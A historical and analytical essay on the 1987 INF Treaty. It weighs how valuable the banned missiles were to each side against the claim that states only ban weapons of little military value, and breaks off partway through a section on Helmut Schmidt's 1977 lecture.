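# The 1987 INF Treaty: how two rivals destroyed a class of missiles, and what that shows about cooperation on dangerous technology

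## The treaty, the missiles and the claim it is used to test

President Ronald Reagan of the United States and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. It obliged both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, to make no more of them, and to let each other's inspectors check. It stayed in force for a little over thirty-one years, until the United States withdrew in August 2019.

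Earlier nuclear agreements between the two countries had set ceilings. This one was the first to reduce nuclear arms, according to *INF Treaty*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group. Reagan made the same point at the signing, telling his guests that the treaty "didn't simply codify the status quo," as the historians Gassert, Geiger and Wentker recount in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*.

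Many writers on arms control argue that states seldom give up a weapon that works, and that most successful bans have covered weapons of little use. Yet in the INF Treaty, two hostile powers agreed to scrap missiles that were mostly modern and newly installed. The missiles may have been worth less than they looked, the general claim may need correcting, or something else, such as the improving relations between Washington and Moscow, may explain the result.

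### Missiles, ranges and the American promise

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc to its target, like a thrown stone. A cruise missile is closer to a small pilotless aircraft. The treaty, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, defines it as one that "sustains flight through the use of aerodynamic lift" over most of its path. A ballistic missile covers 2,000 kilometres in about a quarter of an hour, while a cruise missile flying at the speed of an airliner takes more than two hours but can escape radar for much of the way by flying low.

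The warhead is the part that explodes, and it may be nuclear or conventional. The launcher is the vehicle or fixed stand that fires the missile. Launchers, missiles and warheads do not come in equal numbers, which complicates any bargain over them. The Soviet SS-20 (NATO's name for the RSD-10 Pioneer, which Moscow first deployed in 1976) carried three warheads, each of which could strike a different target. The American ground-launched cruise missile, or GLCM, had one warhead, but its launcher held four missiles. The United States began stationing GLCMs in Western Europe in 1983, along with another new weapon, the Pershing II, a ballistic missile with one warhead.

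The treaty sorted missiles into two groups by range. Intermediate-range missiles could fly between 1,000 and 5,500 kilometres, and shorter-range missiles between 500 and 1,000. The upper limit matched the distance at which earlier Soviet-American negotiations had begun to count a missile as intercontinental.

Europe cared so much about this band because of geography. Moscow is about 2,500 kilometres from Paris and nearly 8,000 from Washington, so an SS-20 in the western Soviet Union could reach every capital in Western Europe but not the United States. American missiles of similar range could not reach the Soviet Union from Kansas, but they could from West Germany. Moscow could therefore use these weapons to threaten America's allies, while Washington could use them to threaten the Soviet homeland from close by.

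Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening an unbearable reply. The United States also promised to use its nuclear forces to defend its allies, a policy called extended deterrence. The weakness of this promise was that if Soviet forces struck Hamburg, an American president would have to order a nuclear reply knowing that Soviet missiles could then destroy Chicago. While the United States held a large lead in long-range weapons, Europeans could believe that a president might take that risk. The US Department of Defense's summary of the treaty dates the end of that lead to the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union reached rough parity in strategic arms, and notes that the SS-20 began to replace older Soviet missiles shortly afterwards.

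The combination worried West European governments more than either fact would have alone. Moscow now had an accurate, mobile missile for use against Europe, and the United States would risk the destruction of its own cities if it answered from American soil. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, argued publicly in 1977 that the West needed a response, and in 1979 NATO decided to offer talks on such missiles while preparing to install new American ones. NATO reasoned that missiles on European soil would make the American promise to defend Europe more believable, because a war there would involve American nuclear weapons from the start.

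### What the treaty required

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Each country had to eliminate its missiles in both range groups, along with their launchers and support equipment, and never have such systems again. They had eighteen months to eliminate the shorter-range missiles and three years for the intermediate-range ones. The ban applied whether the missiles carried nuclear, conventional or "exotic" warheads, as the two governments confirmed in a clarification adopted in the spring of 1988. The treaty also forbade production and flight tests, and it gave each side the right to inspect the other's missile sites for thirteen years. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, who took part in the negotiations, describe the verification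 in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* as some of the most intrusive in the history of arms control.

The treaty covered only missiles launched from the ground. Both countries kept their intercontinental missiles and every missile they could fire from a ship, a submarine or an aircraft, so one could argue that the sacrifice was small. The preamble, which the Los Angeles Times (1987) printed the day after the signing, gives the treaty's objective as "strengthening strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, a situation is stable when neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis. Missiles that arrive within minutes reduce stability, because a government that fears losing its command posts before it can reply has a motive to fire early.

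### The low-value thesis and where it comes from

The idea that states ban only the weapons they can spare is older than nuclear arms. In 1928 the scholar M. W. Royse examined the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, where governments had tried to write rules for new weapons. He observed that the delegates kept the high-explosive shell, the mine and the torpedo. They condemned expanding bullets, which he thought inefficient, and free balloons, which he thought useless. He concluded that a weapon's chance of restriction ran "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

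Two legal scholars revived the argument in 2015 with longer lists of cases. Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, examined weapons from poison and the crossbow to cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. He identified six traits that affect whether states will accept rules on a weapon: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether army doctors can treat the wounds, how far it disrupts the existing order of power, and its notoriety with the public. He judges effectiveness to be probably the most important, and distinguishes weapons that reach enemy targets that were out of reach before from weapons that can win a war outright.

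Watts applies his point about access to delivery vehicles as well as weapons. He finds that states have been especially reluctant to accept limits on means of delivery that improve their reach, and he gives the example of the 1899 Hague ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The ban expired after five years. Delegates renewed it in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal, and it did nothing to restrain bombing in later wars. The SS-20 and the Pershing II were delivery vehicles that gave their owners a faster or surer way to hit targets deep in enemy territory. Armies had also already deployed them, which Watts treats as another sign of resistance to an outright ban. Of his six traits, only notoriety clearly favored a ban, since West Europeans had protested against the missiles in large numbers.

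Rebecca Crootof's *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) lists eight traits that successful weapons bans have in common. Bans do better when the weapon causes needless suffering, when it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, when it is ineffective, and when other means can achieve the same military end. They also do better when the prohibition is clear and narrow, when earlier rules exist, when the public cares, and when enough of the relevant states commit themselves. Most failed bans, she adds, targeted extremely effective weapons that could do something no other weapon of the time could do.

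That last feature differs from plain effectiveness, because a formidable weapon may add little to an arsenal that has other ways to do the same job. A weapon's marginal military value is what it adds to a force that keeps all its other weapons, and this is what matters to a government deciding whether to sign. A country that can hit a bridge with a missile from a submarine loses less by scrapping its land-based missile. Several of Crootof's remaining traits also fit the INF Treaty rather well. The range limits drew a fairly clear line, and only two states had to commit. The treaty may therefore have succeeded partly because of conditions unrelated to the missiles' military value.

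Neither study was designed to explain a treaty of this kind. Crootof's list of cases omits it. Watts writes about the law of war, which mostly governs what soldiers may use in battle, and his statement that only general principles restrain nuclear weapons refers to that body of law. The INF Treaty governed what two states could own in peacetime. A rule about use has to hold even when an army is losing and the forbidden weapon might save it, so evidence that such rules collapse for effective weapons is weaker evidence about whether states will keep a promise not to own them at all.

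*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) builds on these two lists to examine whether governments could limit military uses of AI. Paul Scharre is director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Megan Lamberth is a former fellow there. They sort the conditions for success under two headings, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is whether states want the limit, which depends on how the weapon's military value compares with its "horribleness". Feasibility is whether a limit can hold if they do want it, which depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it, whether they can verify each other's conduct, and how many of them have to join.

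Scharre and Lamberth use "horribleness" broadly, to cover cruel injuries and indiscriminate killing but also threats to the political order and the danger of instability. They place the INF missiles under instability because the missiles gave so little warning. They group the treaty with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the agreements that kept weapons of mass destruction off the seabed and out of orbit. They argue that all of these succeeded at least for a time, particularly where only a few states had to cooperate.

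They also qualify the general claim. They agree that most successful bans have covered weapons that were not particularly effective, but they call it "oversimplified" to conclude that states cannot ban a weapon with military value. Their main example is poison gas, which forces enemy troops into masks that restrict their sight, breathing and aim. This is a real advantage in battle, yet most states have refrained from using gas. Crootof makes the same concession, also citing gas, and adds that the United States had moved towards the ban on anti-personnel mines while still maintaining that the mines were useful. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by Lamberth and Scharre, restates the general pattern that arms control succeeds most often for weapons "that are not especially valuable" and cites the INF Treaty as a success that later crumbled.

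Scharre and Lamberth describe desirability as a balance between a state's wish to keep a weapon and its wish to see its adversary without it. Let V be what a country's own missiles are worth to it, and H what it would gain if its rival's missiles vanished. A mutual ban attracts that country when H is greater than V, even if V is large, and a treaty needs this to be true for both countries.

However, two rivals will both want to abolish a weapon without a side payment only if it harms them in some way beyond what it transfers from one to the other, such as by using up money or by creating a risk that a false alarm starts a war. Suppose instead that each side's gain was exactly the other's loss. America would then gain from the removal of Soviet missiles exactly what those missiles had been worth to Moscow, and the Soviet Union would gain what the American missiles had been worth to Washington.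 America would want the ban only if the Soviet missiles were worth more to Moscow than the American ones were to Washington, and the Soviet Union would want it only if they were worth less. Both cannot be true. This is why it matters that the INF missiles were destabilising as well as useful. But a short flight time gave the Pershing II much of its military value and also made it dangerous in a crisis, so V and H may have risen together.

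### A strong form and a weak form

Writers use the low-value thesis in two forms. The strong form holds that rivals agree to give up a weapon only when it has little military value to them, while the weak form holds that low value makes agreement more likely. Royse, who wrote "more or less", belongs with the weak form. So does the American military lawyer W. Hays Parks. Crootof cites him for the view that law always gives way to effective weapons, but in 1977 he claimed only that it usually does. Watts also qualifies the claim, with "rarely", and Scharre and Lamberth reject the strong form.

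Authors tend to return to the strong form of the claim when they turn from the past to the future. Crootof grants that effective weapons can sometimes be banned, but she forecasts that states "will be unwilling" to give up lawful and uniquely effective weapons, and infers that a complete ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely to succeed. She may well be right, but a historical tendency supports only a probabilistic forecast, and the probability can change with other conditions.

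A single good counterexample would refute the strong form of the thesis, so the argument is mostly over what counts as one. The government that gave up the weapon must have valued it at the time, and the evidence for this must predate the deal: what its generals said, what they had planned to do with the weapon, and how much money was still going into it. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the surrender of a weapon becomes the proof that nobody wanted it. The weapon must also have added something that other weapons did not, or a defender of the thesis can reply that they did the same job. Finally, the state must have actually disarmed. The destruction of 2,692 missiles under inspection easily meets this last condition, so the INF case depends on the others. The missiles may also have been valuable to one side and dispensable to the other. The strong form would still fail, since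 one party would have given up something it valued, but the lesson would be narrower, that a state may part with a valuable weapon if it gets enough in return.

The weak form is a claim about tendencies, so no single treaty can refute it. Evidence against it would have to come from a large set of weapons that rivals might have limited, including those nobody tried to limit. Someone would have to rate each weapon's value without looking at the outcome, and then find that valuable weapons came under agreements about as often as useless ones. Neither Crootof's list nor Watts's can support such a test, because both consist of attempts that became famous. Crootof also warns that her list is not exhaustive and does not show how much each trait matters. The INF Treaty is therefore only one data point, and it fits the weak form poorly if the missiles were valuable.

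### The rival reading

Another explanation focuses on the leaders who signed the treaty rather than on the missiles. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "Evil Empire" four years before the ceremony, but by December 1987 he was trading jokes with Gorbachev over a Russian proverb. The World's *As landmark nuclear treaty fades, its Cold War authors ask ‘What next?’* (2019) presents the treaty as a symbol of growing détente. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) reports that negotiations had faltered repeatedly but began to show progress once Gorbachev took office in March 1985. According to this explanation, the treaty depended on a thaw, a lasting fall in hostility that shows in policy both inside and outside the weapons talks, and rivals do not reach deep agreements without one, meaning agreements that make the parties act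 very differently from how they would otherwise have acted.

The literature that produced the low-value thesis also contains some support for this. Watts concedes that political factors "may even take precedence" over the traits of the weapon, and that timing and personalities can be decisive. Scharre and Lamberth observe that arms control needs some trust, which is scarcest in the intense rivalries where limits would do most good. But they also note that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded a number of successful treaties "despite their mutual hostility". Anyone who credits the thaw for the INF Treaty has to explain why those earlier agreements did not need one. The obvious explanation is that they required less, since most of them capped arsenals or kept weapons out of places where neither side had yet put any.

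The direction of cause is also open to doubt. Gassert and colleagues call the treaty a decisive step towards ending the Cold War, which would make it partly a source of the thaw. *The INF Treaty*, an article from the US National Defense University, credits NATO's nuclear deterrence and diplomacy with bringing Moscow to negotiate. On that account, pressure led to the treaty, and the two sides did not need to be friendly first.

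The low-value thesis and the thaw reading can both be true, since low value could make agreements likelier and a thaw could make them likelier still. A thaw can also lower V without any change in the missile, because a missile that would help to fight a war loses value as the war becomes less probable. It can help feasibility too, by making foreign inspectors easier to accept. If the missiles were valuable in 1983 and both sides gave them up in a thaw, that would count heavily against the strong form of the low-value thesis, unless its defenders could show that the thaw had made the missiles nearly worthless by 1987. But it would not show that rivals will trade away valuable weapons while relations stay bad. Whether the treaty can be evidence for that depends on how far relations had improved when the two governments struck the main bargains.

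## How much the missiles were worth to each side

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes the missiles that the INF Treaty banned as weapons "considered to be key to both nations' security strategies". If this is right, the strong version of the claim that the missiles had little value is wrong. But even a very good weapon can add little military value to an existing arsenal, and it can matter to an alliance's politics while letting its generals hit almost no new targets. People who disagree about the value of the INF missiles often have different kinds of value in mind.

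### Old missiles and new ones

Before the SS-20, the Soviet Union threatened Western Europe with two older missiles, the SS-4 and the SS-5. Bohlen and colleagues describe them as inaccurate, hard to move and hard to hide, with one warhead each. They burned liquid fuel, so crews needed a long time to prepare them for firing, which gave American reconnaissance some chance of noticing. NATO hoped, without saying so, to destroy them before launch if a war came. *The Washington Summit*, the Los Angeles Times' list of the banned weapons from when the two leaders signed the treaty, says the SS-4 had been in service since 1961 and flew about 1,900 kilometres from a fixed base.

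The SS-20 removed most of these weaknesses. Its solid-fuel motor shortened launch preparations, and its crew could keep it hidden until they raised it to fire. It had a range of 5,000 kilometres and carried three warheads. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, it was accurate to about 300 metres and could reach all of Europe, including Britain and Spain. A miss of 300 metres makes little difference to a nuclear strike on a port or an airfield, though it can matter against a buried command post.

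Mobility was probably the most important change. NATO governments had to assume that many SS-20s would survive the opening of a war and remain a threat throughout it, because they could no longer count on destroying the missiles on the ground. Mobility also gave Soviet commanders somewhat less reason to fire the SS-20 early in a crisis than the SS-4, since they could be more confident that it would survive.

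American officials had their own worry, that the Soviet Union could turn the SS-20, which fell outside the limits on strategic arms, into a missile that threatened the United States. Costlow (2024), in *The INF Treaty, Extended Deterrence, and Assurance*, notes that the SS-20 was essentially an intercontinental missile, the SS-16, without its third stage, and that Soviet engineers could have added the stage fairly easily.

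Both American missiles were adapted from other weapons. The US Army already had 108 Pershing IA launchers in West Germany, with a range of about 800 kilometres, and was developing a version with better guidance and the same range. When NATO asked for an answer to the SS-20, army engineers found they could extend the new version's range to about 1,800 kilometres, and it became the Pershing II. The GLCM was the navy's Tomahawk cruise missile launched from a truck. Bohlen and colleagues call it extremely accurate and hard to observe or intercept.

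| Missile | Range | Warheads | Basing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-4 (Soviet) | about 1,900 km | 1 | fixed sites, liquid fuel |
| SS-20 (Soviet) | about 5,000 km | 3 | mobile, solid fuel |
| Pershing IA (American) | about 800 km | 1 | mobile |
| Pershing II (American) | 1,800 km by the American figure, 2,400 km by the Soviet one | 1 | mobile |
| GLCM (American) | up to about 2,500 km | 1, with four missiles to a launcher | mobile |

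Both governments were still interested in these weapons when they agreed to scrap them. The treaty's data annex, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), lists 18 American ground-launched cruise missiles at Molesworth in England on 1 November 1987, five weeks before the signing. The Americans were still preparing a new base there. The Soviet Union had tested its own ground-launched cruise missile, the SSC-X-4, but had not yet deployed it. The 1987 edition of *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon's regular survey of Soviet forces, forecast that the missile might enter service that year. These facts all predate the deal, so they can fairly be used to test the claim that the missiles had little value.

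### What each side feared

The SS-20 had at least twice the range of either American missile and carried three times as many warheads. Even so, the Pershing II alarmed Moscow more than the SS-20 alarmed Washington.

Part of the reason was warning time. NATO's experts calculated that a Pershing II would take 15 to 20 minutes to reach its target, while Soviet officials and Western peace campaigners said 5 to 8. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) traces the difference to radar and reconnaissance. In the spring of 1983, West German diplomats worked out that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. Subtracting that from NATO's flight time leaves 5 to 10 minutes, close to the Soviet figure, which counted only the time Moscow's leaders would have to decide what to do.

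The two governments also disagreed about the Pershing II's range. American negotiators put it at no more than 1,800 kilometres, and the Soviet side claimed 2,400, enough to hit Moscow. According to the coordinates in the data annex, each of the three Pershing II bases in southern West Germany was a little over 2,000 kilometres from Moscow, so by the American figure a missile fired from its base would have fallen short. But crews could drive the missiles out of their bases, and the annex marks out a deployment area that ran east to the twelfth meridian, near the East German and Czechoslovak borders. Its north-eastern corner was roughly 1,800 kilometres from Moscow, so a cautious Soviet planner had reason to worry even if he believed the American figure.

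Gorbachev would have feared a decapitating strike, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces before they can order a reply. The Pershing II was dangerous as the start of a larger attack. It could not have disarmed the Soviet Union by itself, because it had only 108 operational launchers in Europe, with one warhead each, against nearly 1,400 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, besides those on submarines. Gorbachev later wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". Memoirs are weak evidence of what a leader thought at the time, but Gassert and colleagues found that he had used nearly the same image in October 1986, while preparing for his Reykjavik summit with Reagan, more than a year before he signed the treaty.

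The GLCM worried Moscow less than the Pershing II because it was slow, which gave its target time to react. In 1986 Soviet officials hinted that they could accept a limited number of GLCMs in Europe if no Pershing IIs came with them. This is useful evidence of how Moscow ranked the two missiles, because the officials were bargaining and had something to lose by getting it wrong.

NATO's fear of the SS-20 was different, because the missile could not decapitate the United States or even reach most of it. According to Bohlen and colleagues, American officials did not at first find it especially threatening. They reasoned that nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe and American strategic weapons, some of which Washington had assigned to the war plan of NATO's supreme commander, already countered it, though they worried that the aircraft were becoming vulnerable. Most of the alarm came from the European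 allies. The SS-4 could already devastate their cities, so they worried less about the damage the SS-20 could do than about the doubt it cast on whether Washington would respond.

### What each side kept

The Soviet Union could still destroy Western Europe after giving up the SS-20. By independent estimates from December 1987, it had 6,846 warheads on intercontinental missiles, 3,287 on submarine missiles and 1,170 on bombers. Many of these weapons could have struck London or Bonn as well as Chicago. Bohlen and colleagues call this remaining force "strategic insurance" and suggest that Moscow accepted the loss of its INF missiles because it believed a force able to deter the United States could also deter Britain, France and China.

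The Soviet Union was also introducing newer weapons. *Soviet Military Power* reported that the AS-15, an air-launched cruise missile, was already operational on more than 50 Bear H bombers, and that a sea-launched cruise missile was close to service. The treaty abolished the SSC-X-4, a ground-launched missile of the same generation, but did not cover these two. The Pentagon also described rapid improvement in Soviet short-range missiles, and those that flew less than 500 kilometres remained legal.

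The ban did remove one group of close substitutes for the SS-20, the shorter-range SS-12 and SS-23. From East Germany and Czechoslovakia, these missiles could have hit many of the West European targets that the SS-20 covered from deep inside the Soviet Union. In November 1987 the Soviet Union had 387 shorter-range missiles in the field, while the United States had none deployed and about 170 old Pershing IAs in storage. This part of the bargain fits the low-value thesis least well, because Moscow gave up a deployed force in return for Washington's promise not to build one, and the Soviet military was angry about losing the SS-23 in particular.

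The SS-20's role in Asia also suggests that it was not dispensable. The annex lists 162 of the missiles at bases in Siberia, from which they threatened China and could also reach Japan and South Korea. China was not a party to the treaty and gave up nothing, and some Soviet officers had misgivings about this during the negotiations, according to Gassert and colleagues. The Soviet Union could still have struck China with its longer-range weapons, but it had lost a missile suited to that purpose.

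The GLCM was even easier for the United States to replace, because the navy kept the same missile at sea. The United States also kept submarine-launched ballistic missiles, nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe and short-range weapons such as the Lance missile. It had given up intermediate-range missiles before, dropping the Thor and the Jupiter in the early 1960s once it had missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil. When Schmidt raised the alarm in 1977, the United States had nothing like the SS-20 in development.

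Moscow would have been less willing to give up a weapon that had no substitute. In a paper published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, US intelligence analysts considered whether the Soviet Union might agree to abolish all ballistic missiles, and found "strong and compelling reasons" for it to refuse. By their count, ballistic missiles carried well over 90 per cent of Soviet intercontinental nuclear weapons (the independent estimates above give just under 90 per cent), and Moscow was already modernising them at great expense. Neither country relied on its INF missiles to that extent.

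### The missiles as a share of each arsenal

The data annex makes it possible to be more exact. It lists 30 SS-20 bases in the western Soviet Union with 243 deployed missiles, and 18 bases in Siberia with 162. That makes 405 missiles, and at three warheads each they carried

405 × 3 = 1,215 warheads,

of which 729 were in the west. The Soviet Union had 11,303 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers. The SS-20 force therefore made up 1,215 out of 12,518, or a little under 10 per cent of the two forces combined. The true share of the whole arsenal was lower, since this sum leaves out Soviet battlefield weapons, naval weapons and air defence missiles.

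The figure could also be higher, depending on how missiles in storage are counted. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 654 SS-20s. With a full set of three warheads each, they would have carried 1,962, or about 15 per cent of the same sum. There is some case for the larger figure, because a mobile launcher can fire again if its crew has a second missile. But a reload is worth less than a missile that is ready to fire, especially in a nuclear war.

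The United States had 120 Pershing IIs and 309 GLCMs deployed in Europe, counting spares, each with one warhead. These 429 warheads made up less than 2 per cent of the American stockpile at the time, which held about 24,250 warheads and bombs. Had NATO completed its plan for 572 missiles, the share would have been about 2.4 per cent. These percentages are smaller than the Soviet ones partly because the American total includes battlefield and naval weapons, so the gap should not be given much weight. Gassert and colleagues estimate that all the missiles the two countries destroyed made up 3 to 4 per cent of the existing nuclear arsenals.

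Both countries were also adding to the rest of their forces. In 1987 the United States deployed almost 700 new strategic weapons, including 200 warheads on the new MX missile and about 400 bombs, and the Soviet Union deployed more than 550. Some of these replaced older weapons, so the totals rose by less. Still, the United States installed more new strategic warheads that year than it had on all its INF missiles in Europe.

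Counting warheads treats a bomb on an aircraft in Missouri as equal to a Pershing II in Swabia. The count is a fair guide to how many targets a country can destroy by the end of a war, and by that measure neither side lost much. But it is a poor guide to what a country can destroy in the first fifteen minutes, or to what its allies believe it will do.

### When giving up a good weapon makes sense

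The evidence on substitutes makes it possible to open up V, the worth of a country's own missiles, which has to be smaller than H, its gain from the disappearance of the rival's, before a ban attracts it. Let J be the worth of the whole job that a country's missiles do, and let c be the share of that job that its other weapons could take over. Let k be the cost of diverting those weapons, such as having fewer warheads left to deter someone else. Then

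V = (1 − c) × J + k,

and the country should accept the ban if

H > (1 − c) × J + k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SS-20's job was worth 10 to Moscow, that other Soviet weapons could do 80 per cent of it, and that diverting them from other uses meant a loss of 1. Then V is the 2 they could not replace plus that 1, or 3. If getting rid of the American missiles was worth 5, the ban was a good bargain. A Soviet general who compared 5 with 10 would have called it a terrible one. He would have been right about how good the missile was, but he would have ignored the other weapons that could do most of its job.

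Substitutes reduce H as well, because the rival also keeps its other weapons. Scrapping the SS-20 did not make Hamburg safe while the Soviet Union had thousands of other warheads able to destroy it. So the fact that each side had substitutes does not, on its own, explain why anyone wanted the treaty. A ban is most attractive to a country whose own missile is easy to replace and whose rival's missile is not. This fits the Soviet position in 1987 fairly well. Moscow could cover most of the SS-20's targets with other weapons, but it seems to have regarded the Pershing II, which was fast and close to Moscow, as a different kind of threat. Its willingness in 1986 to tolerate some GLCMs also fits, since the United States would still have had the same missile at sea if they were scrapped.

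The treaty also has to be compared with what would have happened without it, which in 1987 was a growing American missile force in Europe. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders preferred to give up all their INF missiles rather than accept American ones under a treaty that made them legitimate. H therefore covered the American missiles still to come as well as the 429 already there.

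For the United States, both sides of the inequality were smaller, at least in military terms. It had substitutes for its own missiles, which reduced their worth, and the Soviet Union had substitutes for the SS-20, which reduced the gain from eliminating it. The worth of an American missile in Europe also depended partly on whether the SS-20 existed. Ford (2025), in *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*, argues that NATO deployed its missiles to meet what it saw as an existential threat, not to bargain them away, and that the treaty restored the position before the SS-20. Ford was the US assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation when the United States left the treaty. If he is right, much of V disappeared with the Soviet missiles, and the inequality should use the worth of a Pershing II in a Europe without SS-20s. NATO in fact ended up somewhat better off than before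 the SS-20, because the treaty eliminated the SS-4s as well.

### The case against the treaty in the West

Many of the treaty's Western critics rejected this step. They thought that even if the Soviet Union had no SS-20s, NATO needed missiles in Europe that could strike Soviet territory. General Bernard Rogers, who commanded NATO's forces in Europe until June 1987, held this view and was among the best-known opponents of the deal. Richard Nixon, the former president, and Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, warned in the spring of 1987 against removing the missiles while leaving the Soviet advantage in conventional forces in place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the American armed services, supported the treaty.

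The critics based their case on flexible response, NATO's strategy of threatening to escalate in steps, from conventional forces up to intercontinental missiles, if it could not stop an attack at a lower level. Some people in Washington had opposed the zero option from the start because they wanted a limited number of American missiles to stay in Europe as a step in between. General Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, reportedly said that the treaty would leave NATO to choose between a conventional defeat and the use of strategic weapons.

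Costlow collects several versions of this argument. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense who supported the treaty, told the Senate that it made deterrence depend more on long-range American weapons. The scholar William Van Cleave, who opposed it, added that the strategic balance was "decidedly adverse to the United States", so NATO was relying more on a weaker part of its deterrent. Colin Gray, another strategist, argued that the missiles had hidden a disagreement between the allies. Americans liked nuclear weapons in Europe because they offered a way to fight there without American and Soviet strikes on each other's homelands, whereas Europeans wanted a "short fuse" from a Soviet invasion to an American strategic attack. The missiles could satisfy both, and removing them revived the disagreement.

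Gassert and colleagues give the opposite account of the American interest. In their view, Washington was relieved to lose the missiles because it could again decide how to answer a Soviet attack on Europe without an automatic slide into nuclear war. Which account is right depends on how the Soviet Union would have responded to a Pershing II strike on its territory. If it had retaliated only against Europe, the missiles would have kept war away from American cities, as Gray thought. If it had treated the strike as an American attack and retaliated against the United States, the missiles would have been a tripwire, and removing them made the United States safer but weakened its promise to Europe. Nobody could know the answer in 1987, and much of the missiles' deterrent effect may have depended on that uncertainty.

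Allied governments had mixed feelings about scrapping the shorter-range missiles as well. Some officials feared it would further weaken the link with America. The United States was willing to leave those missiles out of the treaty, but then the Europeans would have had to accept new American missiles to match the Soviet ones, and they did not want to repeat the domestic fight they had just been through. In June 1987 NATO accepted the wider ban and stressed that it would keep its nuclear-capable aircraft. The missiles gave host governments a military benefit but also caused them political trouble, which a full account of V would subtract. Lord Carrington, NATO's secretary general, played down the loss, saying that the link across the Atlantic was "not a function of one particular weapons system" and pointing to the 330,000 American troops in Europe.

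Ambassador Edward Rowny, an arms control adviser to Reagan, replied to Scowcroft for the administration that NATO would still have nuclear-capable aircraft, sea-launched missiles and weapons with ranges below 500 kilometres. He was right, but American officials had worried in the late 1970s that those aircraft were becoming more vulnerable. The navy's Tomahawks were a better substitute for striking targets, since they were nearly the same weapon as the GLCM, but a missile on a ship that can sail away reassures a nervous ally less than one on the ally's own soil.

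Many senators seem to have accepted that the remaining forces would have to make up for the loss of the missiles. John Warner, a Republican senator, noted that the "overwhelming majority" of witnesses wanted the United States to modernize its conventional, chemical and short-range nuclear forces after the treaty. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, proposed a new air-to-surface missile and a successor to the Lance missile. Even Paul Warnke, who usually favored further nuclear reductions, advised against talks on weapons with ranges below 500 kilometers while the Soviet Union had the advantage in conventional forces.

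Reagan submitted the treaty in January 1988, in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), and the Senate approved it in May by 93 votes to 5. The large majority shows that senators thought it was a good exchange, in which the Soviet Union would destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The demand for replacements suggests they still thought the American missiles were worth something.

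Most of those replacements never arrived. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the Lance successor and, in September 1991, the new air-launched missile, and he moved nuclear Tomahawks from ships and submarines into storage. Costlow treats this as a lesson in unintended consequences, since the treaty's supporters had relied on forces that the United States then gave up. By 1991, however, the Warsaw Pact had collapsed, and the cancellations reflect the reduced danger more than the missiles' value in 1987. They are therefore weak evidence that the middle rungs of the escalation ladder had never mattered very much.

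### Where the value was

The INF missiles were valuable as military equipment. The SS-20 and the Pershing II were much better than the weapons they replaced, both governments were still investing in the class in 1987, and Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II enough to make large concessions to have it removed. The low-value thesis can't be defended by claiming that the two countries scrapped obsolete weapons, because that was true only of the SS-4s, the SS-5s and the old Pershings.

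The missiles added little military value for most purposes, since each side could still destroy nearly all the same targets without them. The exceptions were the Pershing II's speed against targets deep in the western Soviet Union, the convenience of the SS-20 against China, and perhaps the SS-23. Their value to extended deterrence is the hardest to judge, because it depended on what allies and adversaries believed. Schlesinger and Carington both wanted the treaty but disagreed about how much of that value the alliance would lose.

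The strong form of the thesis therefore holds only if "military value" means marginal value, or what a weapon adds to an existing arsenal, and even then it fits imperfectly. A defender has to argue that a missile that could reach the edge of Moscow in a quarter of an hour added little to the American arsenal, although Soviet leaders clearly thought it added a great deal.

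## How deployment created something to trade, 1977 to 1984

In 1977 NATO wanted the Soviet Union to give up a type of missile but had nothing comparable to offer in return. By the end of 1983 American missiles were arriving in Britain and West Germany. Each side now had something the other wanted removed, but they still had no agreement.

### Schmidt's lecture

On 28 October 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, gave a lecture to the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London (Schmidt 1977). Much of it dealt with trade and developing countries, but its lasting effect came from a passage on nuclear arms. The superpowers were negotiating limits on their intercontinental weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Schmidt complained that they had forgotten missiles such as the SS-20, which fell into what Gassert and colleagues call a "grey area". If a treaty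 set equal limits on intercontinental weapons, the Soviet lead in intermediate-range missiles would matter more.

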